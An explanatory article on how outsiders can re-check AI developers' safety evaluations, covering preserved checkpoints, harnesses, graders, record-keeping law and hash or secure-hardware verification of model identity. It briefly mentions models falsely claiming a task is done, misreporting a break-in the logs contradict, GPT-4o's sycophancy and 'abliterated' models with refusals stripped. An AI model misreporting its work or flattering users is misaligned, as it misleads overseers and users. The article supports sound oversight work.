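# Re-checking an AI developer's safety results on preserved copies of the model

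## What re-evaluating a safety result means

Re-evaluating an AI safety result means that someone outside the company retests a claim the company has made about its own model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and bad behaviour, and publish a summary of the results, usually in a system card or model report. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, and with what restrictions. Outsiders have reason to want an independent check because the developer builds the model, picks the tests, runs them and marks the answers. The most direct way to do this is to keep a copy of the model as it was when it was tested, and run the test on that copy again.

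Reading the published report closely is seldom enough to re-check a safety result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares what three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 (for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) disclosed about their chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report had useful details that the other two lacked. Since even these reports left gaps, a reader probably cannot reproduce a developer's tests from its report alone.

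### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. After the main training run, they usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behavior, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, two checkpoints from the same project may behave differently even if only a little fine-tuning separates them, and a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

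Users never handle a checkpoint; they reach the model by name, through an app or a programming interface (API). A snapshot is a fixed version of the model that the provider offers under a separate name, often with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Some writers don't separate the two terms. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines checkpoints as saved snapshots of a model's parameters. The difference matters because a checkpoint is a file that someone can store securely, while a user of a snapshot has only its name and relies on the provider to keep serving the same model under it.

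A deployed model's name refers to the whole system that users interact with, and the weights are only one part of it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the other parts as one or more system prompts (standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's message), software that fetches documents for the model to read, classifiers that look for misuse, the settings for generating text, the hardware and the serving software. Providers change these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

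Safeguards are the measures that limit what users can get out of the system. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so a checkpoint includes that safeguard. Filters, monitors and account blocks are separate software, so they are missing if someone stores only the checkpoint.

The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, the tools the model may use, its memory, the number of retries and the limits on time or text. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies retained memory, tool policies and workflows as parts that can alter behaviour while the weights stay the same. The grader is the person, program or model that scores the outputs. A short program can grade arithmetic, but a laboratory protocol needs an expert or a model standing in for one, and both make mistakes. A published score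 such as "18%" therefore describes a checkpoint tested in a particular harness and scored by a particular grader, and changing any of the three can change the score.

### Three kinds of claim

Developers use safety results to support claims of three kinds, and each kind needs its own sort of checking.

Some claims are about what the model can do. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says these assessments usually test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself. For example, a developer might give its model a hundred hacking exercises, see it solve eighteen, and conclude that it could not mount a serious attack unaided.

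Other claims are about how well the safeguards hold. For example, the developer might hire people to spend two weeks trying to trick the finished product into explaining how to grow a pathogen, and report how many got a usable answer. The claim is that the public cannot get this information from the product, even though the model may well be able to provide it without the safeguards.

The last kind concerns how the model tends to behave, which researchers call its propensities. A tester could give the model a programming task that has no honest solution and count how often it pretends to have finished. Such a test hardly measures ability, since nearly any current model can write "done". The Forum also separates these questions, leaving the effectiveness of safeguards and the alignment of models (whether they behave as people intend) out of its report on capability tests.

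The evidence needed to refute a safety result depends on the kind of claim it makes. A single sound demonstration that a model can do something refutes the claim that it cannot. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that the worst thing a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so a low score is convincing only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full strength, which is called elicitation. A claim about behaviour is normally about frequency, so checking it takes many runs. One transcript of a model lying is little evidence against the claim that it lies in fewer than one case in a hundred.

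The three kinds may also rest on different checkpoints. A model that refuses to answer a question about explosives may still know the answer, so evaluators testing for capability sometimes want a "helpful-only" version with minimal safety training. Brundage and colleagues say developers should let auditors use such versions. A test of safeguards makes sense only on the version that the public will get. Anyone who wants to repeat a model's safety tests must first find out which checkpoint each result came from.

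Evaluators also examine companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 news report, describes assessments of a company's safety protocols alongside tests of a model's capability and problematic behaviour. Assessing protocols can be valuable, but a preserved checkpoint doesn't help with it.

### Where replication fits among outside assessments

*Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) sorts the work of outside assessors by function. It describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or are considering, and states that no prescribed standards exist.

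Confirmation is the function closest to re-evaluation. The assessor works within the developer's own framework and checks whether the developer did the work properly and whether the conclusions follow. The Forum lists three types of confirmation. In replication testing, the assessor reruns key evaluations. In methodology review, the assessor checks whether a test measures what it is supposed to, for example whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In holistic review, the assessor checks the argument from the test results to the release decision for weak steps and unstated assumptions.

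For robustness, assessors use their own methods. They may design new tests, as the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research do, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra hands for its internal testing, as when a biosecurity specialist helps write a test. This help can be useful, but it doesn't check anyone's claim.

Replication is one form of confirmation, and in the strict sense it means using the same method on the same checkpoint. Re-evaluation is broader and covers any later outside test of a claim that rested on the developer's result. A team that uses new methods to test the developer's conclusion on the original checkpoint is re-evaluating it, under the Forum's heading of robustness, but not replicating it.

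The Forum is less strict on this point. It says that replication "may involve a near-identical model version", and that even this, along with full documentation of the original procedure, is often hard to get. A near-identical version may be good enough when the result is far from any threshold that matters. It is least reassuring for the results on which, according to the Forum, assessors most often focus their replication, namely those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold.

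### Four ways of checking a result

"Checking" a safety result can mean quite different things. Suppose the developer with the hacking exercises has a rule that a model needs stronger protections if it solves 20 or more out of 100. The developer reports that its model solved 18 and releases it without those protections.

An outsider might begin by reviewing the documents, which requires no access to the model. A good reviewer may notice that the exercises are closer to puzzles than to real attacks, or that nothing in the report justifies drawing the line at 20. But a document review cannot reveal that the test software crashed on five exercises and recorded them as failures. The Forum concedes that methodology review misses errors of this kind, which appear only when somebody runs the test.

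The outsider could instead re-score the retained samples, which are the stored prompts, outputs, tool logs and scores from the original test. If the grading program rejected three correct solutions because they had an extra space at the end, re-scoring would raise the count to 21 and put the model over the threshold without anyone running it again. Re-scoring cannot show how the model would have done with better tools or more attempts, because the outputs are already fixed. The Forum does not list re-scoring as a separate activity; it falls somewhere between methodology review and replication. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to see prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of outputs, which re-scoring requires, but they report that outside access to internal evaluation results is still very limited, so re-scoring by outsiders remains mostly a proposal.

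Replication goes further, with the outsider loading the original checkpoint into the same harness, with the same limits and grader, and running all hundred exercises again. The result will probably not be exactly 18, because these models rarely produce the same output twice. A result of 17 or 19 would be unremarkable, but 31 would mean that something went wrong in one of the two runs. According to the Forum, replication in practice turns up mistakes in the original code, unnoticed bias in the scoring methods, and models that are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. It also takes a lot of time and computing power, and the developer may be unable to share everything the test depended on.

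Finally, the outsider may test whatever version the company is selling six months later and get 35. This check is the easiest to carry out but also the easiest to misread. The newer version may be better at hacking because the company has trained it further, in which case 18 and 35 are both correct for the versions tested.

Document review, re-scoring and replication bear directly on the original claim because each examines the developer's evidence or the model that produced it. Testing a later model addresses whether the product is safe now, which may be more urgent for a customer or a regulator. Such a test can also raise suspicion about the first result, but it cannot show that the result was wrong.

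The same reasoning explains why replication needs the original checkpoint even when the product's name hasn't changed. If a system is stable, Ristea and Mavroudis argue, a failed replication means either that the original claim was wrong or that the two teams measured differently. If the system may have changed, that change could also explain the failure, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence, because a score of 18 from an altered system might match the original by coincidence.

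In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI attributed this to a training update, which it reversed within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis split any safety claim into two assertions. The first is that a particular configuration passed the test, and the second is that people who use the product under its public name are getting that configuration. A preserved checkpoint lets an outsider examine the first, but if the claim is about safeguards, someone must also have kept the filters and prompts that went with the model. The second depends on a chain of custody, a record linking the model that the developer evaluated to the one it later serves. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine companies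 that serve their own models and seven that host models for others, found that outsiders have very limited ways to connect published evaluations with the system in use.

### How common the practice is

Several leading developers now let outsiders test their models. However, the accounts of current practice by Brundage and colleagues, by the Forum, and by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, do not mention any developer, government institute or regulator that routinely re-tests stored checkpoints after release. This does not prove that nobody does. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts, so a private arrangement could easily go unnoticed.

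Most of the outside testing that developers arrange happens in the weeks before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Academics, customers and others also do plenty of testing after release, but they generally test the public product, and the model behind that product's name can change. Brundage and colleagues call existing assessments one-off "snapshots", and note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them. They add that assessors mostly measure a model's properties and seldom confirm a specific claim, partly because companies have made few claims specific enough to confirm; a claim such as "the risk is acceptable" would be hard for an outsider to replicate.

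Developers' written commitments to replication are also weak. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, including third-party replication of capability evaluations. Anthropic scored highest on that criterion at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, and both left replication to their own discretion. On replication of safeguard stress tests, ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

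Some of the frameworks set a timetable for testing, though seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on that point. Anthropic got full marks for tying its evaluations both to fixed intervals and to changes in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, specified testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to see whether new fine-tuning methods and tools have made them more capable. These timetables are for the developers' own tests, which are meant to catch growing abilities, and don't provide for an outsider to check whether an earlier result was right.

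Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough storage can keep the released checkpoint, and anyone with enough hardware can test it years later without asking permission. An outsider still needs the original harness and grader to repeat the developer's test, and the released checkpoint may not be the one the developer evaluated.

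## What to preserve when a model is tested, and for how long

An outsider can rerun a safety test only if somebody kept the model's weights and everything else the test used. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study with unusually good records, shows some of what else is needed. It describes SimpleAudit, a program for comparing the safety of language models where no standard test exists, such as in Norwegian public services. In each run, one model (the auditor) plays a user and questions the target model over several turns. Another model (the judge) then reads the conversation and grades it from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The program turns the grades into an average score out of 100.

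For every run, SimpleAudit stores the names of the three models, the provider's settings, the turn limit, the sampling parameters, the version of the test scenarios and the judge's marking scheme. It also stores the whole conversation, the verdict, the score and the number of tokens (word fragments) the models processed. The paper reports the numerical precision of each local model and the exact revision of most of the software as well. A company testing an unreleased model needs to preserve all of this and a few other things.

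### The model and the software that ran it

Nobody can ask the model a new question without its weights. SimpleAudit's records include the models' names but not their weights. Gautam and colleagues took their unsafe target models from a single account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If the account's owner deletes the files, nobody without a copy can rerun that part of the experiment. A developer should therefore store the weight files and a hash of each, which is a short string computed from the file and used to check later that it hasn't changed.

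A model also needs its tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens. The weights work properly only with the numbering the developer used in training. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces obvious gibberish. A small mismatch, such as a missing marker at the start of the user's message, is harder to spot. The model may still write fluently but refuse less often, and the tester may mistake this for its normal behaviour.

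For a claim about safeguards, the system prompt and the filters matter as much as the weights. A filter is often a small model that blocks messages scoring above a cut-off, so the developer has to keep the filter's weights and the cut-off too. According to *Silent Updates*, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Two people who test the same GPT-5 model through the two services are therefore testing different safeguards.

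Sampling settings control how the model picks each next token. Gautam and colleagues give these settings in full for the models they ran themselves. For example, they turned off step-by-step reasoning and used a temperature of 0.7, which sets how readily the model picks a less likely token. For GPT-5, which they reached through OpenAI's API, they report only that they used the default parameters. If OpenAI changes a default, anyone repeating the test will have to guess the old value.

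The serving software loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and may use reduced precision. Gautam and colleagues ran most of their validation models at roughly six bits per weight and the largest local one at roughly four. They record the exact revision of llama.cpp, the program that served these models, but their software list omits vLLM, which served the models in a second experiment. Commercial hosts often disclose less. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, but Groq doesn't publish the precision at which it serves the same weights, so a tester who saved every transcript from Groq still wouldn't know exactly how the model had been run.

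### The test and its outputs

The harness is easy to save when the test is a list of questions, but much harder when the model works with tools. In a hacking exercise, the model might attack a practice server that runs an old program with a known security hole. If someone rebuilds that server two years later with current software, the hole may be gone and the exercise impossible. The developer needs to keep a full copy of the server, the tools the model could use, and the limits on its time, text and retries. Saving links instead of copies is risky because the linked files can move. Gautam and colleagues also tested Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and its code moved to a new web address while they were working on the paper.

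The exact prompts are worth preserving because a model's score can depend heavily on them. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 68 out of 100 on SimpleAudit's English scenarios and 23 on its Norwegian ones. A record saying only that the model was tested on safety scenarios would not show which set was used.

The transcripts should cover every run, including those that crashed. For models with their safety training intact, Gautam and colleagues found that the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the score over ten runs, and the gap fell to 0.9 points with nine runs. If a developer stores only one run, or only the final average, an outsider can't see how much the results varied between runs. The developer should also keep the tool logs, since a model may write that it broke into a server when the log shows a failed login.

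The developer should preserve the grader as carefully as the model under test. When the grader is another model, its version, instructions and sampling settings affect the marks, and its provider can withdraw it. When the graders are experts, the developer should keep their instructions and each expert's marks, because disagreements between experts are useful evidence.

Developers also revise their public pages, so the claim itself needs preserving. *Silent Updates* sometimes had to use Internet Archive copies to reconstruct what a provider's documentation used to contain. An outsider can do one part of this work today without anybody's permission by saving a dated copy of the system card.

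### Which checkpoints to keep

From each training run, the developer needs to keep only the checkpoints whose test results it published or relied on when deciding to release the model.

Preserving only the released version often isn't enough. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Yet *Silent Updates* points out that some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants with the safeguards removed. Reporting the highest score is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous, but the released model may never have produced that score.

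Suppose the developer with a hundred hacking exercises and a threshold of 20 tested five checkpoints, which solved 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18. It published the 18 but released the checkpoint that solved 14. An outsider who reran the test on the released model and got 14 might think the developer had made a mistake, even though both numbers are right. It would be worse if the outsider gave the released model better tools and got 18. This would seem to confirm the published result, but the released model would have solved four more exercises than the developer thought it could, and the checkpoint that originally scored 18 might pass 20 with the same tools. Keeping all five checkpoints would let the outsider work out what had happened. If that is too much, the developer should at least keep the checkpoint that scored 18 and the one it released, with a note of which score came from which.

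Helpful-only variants are the most tempting to delete because they would be the most dangerous if they leaked, but capability claims may rest on them. An outsider with the released weights could try to make a substitute by altering the weights to suppress refusals, as was done for the unsafe "abliterated" models in the SimpleAudit study. This is quick, but the substitute may be better or worse at the task than the developer's own helpful-only variant, so a different score on it would not refute the developer's result.

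### What stored outputs can settle

Some disputes can be settled from saved transcripts, without the model. Gautam and colleagues saved the auditor's conversations and had judges of several sizes mark the same ones, using GPT-5's marks as the reference. The smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high-severity failures. The two largest local judges did this about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did it 4% of the time when it marked the conversations again. GPT-5's marks aren't the truth either, but a developer that used the smallest judge would probably have reported that its model was much safer than it was, and anyone with the transcripts could have discovered this.

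Stored results also let an outsider tally them in other ways. In a comparison on Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter version of a model called Borealis beat Google's Gemma 3 of the same size by 43.7 points to 37.6. Borealis also had fewer critical failures overall, but in the scenarios about language its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. Someone choosing a model for a translation desk would want to know this, and could learn it only from results broken down by scenario.

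Developers also use old records to correct their own results. *Silent Updates* mentions that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 corrected an error in earlier reporting. If a company finds a bug in its scoring program but hasn't kept the original outputs, it can withdraw the old score but can't replace it.

Stored outputs cover only the questions that were asked at the time. In SimpleAudit, for example, the judge only reads the conversation, so swapping it requires only the transcripts. The auditor helps to write the conversation, so swapping it changes the questions and therefore the answers, and requires the target model. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, it pushed so hard that the differences between the safe models' scores mostly vanished, which transcripts from a gentler auditor could not have revealed.

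Repeating a capability test with more attempts or better tools requires the model's weights, not just the transcripts. In doping control, the laboratory keeps part of the athlete's sample for a second analysis. A model's checkpoint is the equivalent of that sample, while the transcripts are more like the printout from the first analysis.

### What the law requires

New York nearly adopted a strong rule on test records. In June 2025, state lawmakers passed a version of the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most capable models. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, that version required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, where reasonably possible. Developers had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

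The final law dropped this requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (Morrison Foerster) identifies the amending bill as S8828. Its Assembly counterpart, A9449 (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no duty to keep replicable test records. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) also lists no such duty in its summary of the signed law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

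The new text does contain one retention rule. If a developer blacks out part of a document that it has to publish, it must keep the missing information for five years. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, so the rule would preserve a sentence removed from a summary but not transcripts that were never in it. But the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To judge whether a claim about a test was reasonable, the state's attorney general would want the records that the original bill required. A new state office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, though it is unclear whether that power covers record-keeping.

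The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after they place the model on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counted the ten years from when the developer withdrew the model. For a model withdrawn after three years on the market, the final wording shortens the period after withdrawal from ten years to seven.

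Developers of models that could pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, have further duties under a separate part of the Code, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, and reports of serious incidents for at least five.

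Both of the Code's ten-year rules cover documents and records, and neither requires anyone to keep weights. New York's Act doesn't require it either, and only addresses protecting weights. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's storage of a model. A cautious lawyer who read only this Act would therefore see a reason to delete old checkpoints.

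### Promises to keep weights, and models that disappear

No law requires developers to keep a model's weights, so the decision is theirs. Anthropic has made the clearest commitment. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of research on older models, some users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Re-checking old safety results was not the stated purpose.

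The commitment has two gaps as a basis for re-evaluation. It gives outsiders no right to test the preserved models, so an evaluator would still need Anthropic's permission. It also covers models that Anthropic released or used heavily, so it may leave out checkpoints that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as a helpful-only variant made for a week of testing or an intermediate snapshot that produced one of the published maximums.

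Outsiders normally lose access to a model when the provider retires it, or stops serving it. The date can depend on the host. *Silent Updates* reports that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its API on 15 September 2025, while Bedrock's date was 19 August 2026, about eleven months later. Both Bedrock dates were still in the future when the study appeared, so they are better treated as planned shutdowns than observed ones.

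A second host can give an evaluator a few more months, which may be enough to finish a study that the first retirement interrupted. It is less useful than a preserved checkpoint because the host may apply different filters or precision and serves only the released version. Both models came out in March 2024 and lasted about two years and about a year and a half, respectively, on their makers' services. Under a ten-year rule on documents, the records would be kept for years after such a model was retired, so a regulator in 2033 would have a detailed description of a test but no model to run it on.

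A developer can retire a model without ending all access to it. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available through its API. The developer of a closed model could similarly stop selling access to the public but load the model again for an approved evaluator. Anthropic's commitment makes this possible but does not require it.

### What preservation costs

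Storage is the smallest expense. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Transcripts take up much less. An average SimpleAudit run used 422,000 tokens, or very roughly two megabytes of text, and this is an overestimate because the token count includes the earlier conversation again at every turn. Long tests with tools produce bigger files, and copies of whole servers are bigger still, but storing all of this costs little compared with training the model.

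Keeping a model *runnable* is more expensive. Serving models to the public requires keeping expensive chips ready for each one, and Anthropic gave this cost as its reason for continuing to retire models whose weights it keeps. A preserved model needs chips only while someone is testing it, but its serving software depends on particular drivers, libraries and chips, all of which go out of date. A developer can store a complete copy of the software environment and start it once a year to check it still works. When the original chips are gone, somebody has to adapt the software to new ones, and the adapted version may not behave exactly the same way. Gautam and colleagues didn't hold their hardware fixed either. They can claim their numbers are fully reproducible because they kept the outputs, so nobody has to run the models again to regenerate the results.

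The most serious objection to keeping checkpoints is theft. A thief who copies a dangerous model's weights can use them indefinitely without the provider's filters, and a helpful-only variant won't refuse harmful requests. Every extra checkpoint is another file to guard, perhaps for years after the company has stopped paying attention to it. But old checkpoints don't need to be online. A developer can encrypt them, keep them on disconnected storage and require several people to approve their use, which would be impossible for a model that customers query all day. An old model may also become less dangerous as freely available ones catch up with it, although a pathogen recipe it can produce would still be harmful even if newer models could produce it too.

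The test material is sensitive for different reasons. Gautam and colleagues could publish their raw records because nothing in them was secret, but the transcripts of a biological weapons test may contain the instructions that the safeguards are supposed to block. Harmless prompts also lose their value if they leak, since a later model may be trained on them and score well from memory. Both risks are reasons to restrict who can read the archive, but not to destroy it, because deleting the transcripts would remove the easiest way to check the developer's work.

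How long to keep all this depends on how long anyone relies on the result, which can be well after the model has been retired. Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* publish safety comparisons between successive versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports changes in safety scores relative to Gemini 3 Pro. If the older checkpoint is deleted, nobody can rerun the baseline, even though customers are still using the newer model. The period in New York's original bill, deployment plus five years, would cover many such comparisons. It works badly for open-weight models, because people can keep using them after the developer stops deploying them. A fixed number of years from release is easier to apply to those models. For the most dangerous variants, a developer might reasonably want a shorter period. It could announce the deletion date some months ahead, so that an evaluator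 who doubts a result has time to ask for another test.

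## Confirming that the model under test is the one the developer evaluated

One name can easily cover two different models, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows for OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that people find much easier than AI models do. In December 2024 it tested an early version, o3-preview, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in a low-compute setting and 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize repeated the test. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

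OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. The released model accepted images as well as text, had less computing power for each answer, and had been fine-tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on that data. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller.

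Someone who knew only the model's name and the scores might have thought that ARC Prize had made a mistake in the first test. ARC-AGI doesn't measure safety, but the same confusion could arise with a hacking test, where the released model might be *stronger* than the one the developer tested. ARC Prize learned of the change because OpenAI told it, but an outsider checking a disputed safety result needs a chain of custody that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

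### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates*, by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, looked for such a chain at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. A single rater answered 29 questions about each company's practices, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

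| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety scores | 7 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name now points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 (partly) |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 |

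Anthropic is the partial exception, because it names the snapshot it evaluated, but it takes some of its figures from other checkpoints. A customer also can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters served under that name match the ones Anthropic tested. The scores cover only public evidence, so a company with excellent internal records could still score zero.

GPT-5 is one of the better-documented models in the study. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor finds that gpt-5-2025-08-07 refuses fewer harmful requests than the card reports, the auditor can't tell whether the card is wrong or describes another version.

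DeepSeek's API has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the model behind this name changed across ten documented releases. A tester who recorded the date of a test can use DeepSeek's public notes to work out which version it used, but a tester who recorded only "deepseek-chat" cannot. The version is even harder to identify when testing a chatbot, because none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

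OpenAI's API has also returned a code called system_fingerprint, meant to help customers notice when the system behind a model name changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it over two months, covering six model names. They concluded that none of the names, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify a tested system. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, since OpenAI may have changed only its serving software, but customers have no way to find out whether that is all that changed.

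A name like deepseek-chat works like a branch in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. A branch is a name that moves to each new version. A re-evaluation needs something closer to a Git commit hash, which is computed from the content and always refers to the same version.

### Publishing a hash before the test

The simplest way to confirm the model's identity is to compare hashes of its weight files, which existing tools can compute. Before testing, the developer hashes each file and publishes the hashes or deposits them with an outside body that records the date. An evaluator who later receives the preserved copy hashes the files again. If the developer used a modern hash function, matching hashes show that the files are the same ones the developer had on that date, because there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so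 even the developer of a closed model can publish one.

The date a hash was published matters because a developer that publishes its first one after a dispute begins could choose whichever checkpoint best fits the original score. The developer should also keep the original files, since saving the same weights in another format will change the hash.

A matching hash shows only that the parts the developer chose to hash are unchanged. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested this with a manifest, which is a list of a system's parts combined into one hash. Changing the sampling temperature, or adding an instruction to the template that formats messages for the model, altered between 33% and 78% of the outputs, yet the identity check passed every time because the manifest covered neither. Rewording the system prompt or installing a minor software update, both of which the manifest covered,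 made the check fail every time, although the model's decisions stayed the same. When a check fails, the evaluator therefore still has to investigate whether the change affects safety.

Computing a hash also requires the file, which customers of a closed model don't have. Replicate partly solves this by labelling versions with hashes, so an evaluator can note the hash during a test and request the same version later. *Silent Updates* found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host it examined. Replicate's example shows that a commercial service can offer fixed versions, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version requested. The label also doesn't show that the developer used that version in its own safety tests.

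### Running the test in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip can sign a statement of what software is running there, using a key that never leaves the chip. This is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to tie a test result to a particular model:

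1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The secure environment starts from a published copy of its software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both, which the developer and the auditor check before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's material.
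4. The environment computes hashes of the weights, code and questions, runs the test and produces a single result.
5. The chip signs a record that joins the result to those hashes, and the environment puts the record in a public log.

Unlike a hash alone, this record lets an outsider know which file produced the score. The design also extends to the model that customers use. A second secure environment loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the public log. Otherwise, it signs each answer so the customer can check that it came from the tested model.

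Schnabl and colleagues ran a prototype of the system with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on Amazon's secure servers. They compressed the weights to four bits each to fit in memory. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). At the prices they report, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without a secure environment.

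The compression is a problem for capability tests. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right, while the 16-bit model got 58.9%. The developer can get a signed record proving that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. Testing a weaker version to see whether the model can help build a weapon could give false reassurance.

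Secure GPUs would avoid some of this, and the researchers estimate that they could cut the overhead to around five times. However, they say that secure environments could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models need. Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the hardware, and there are several known ways to attack such systems. Even if the hardware works perfectly, it only proves that the agreed test ran on the given weights. If a bug in the test code counts five correct solutions as failures, the chip will still sign the wrong score.

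### Proving the answers mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model tests, with the weights as the secret numbers. The developer first turns the model's calculations into a long list of mathematical constraints, which yields one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer then runs the test normally and, for each answer, makes a proof that weights with a particular hash produce that answer from the test input. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware company.

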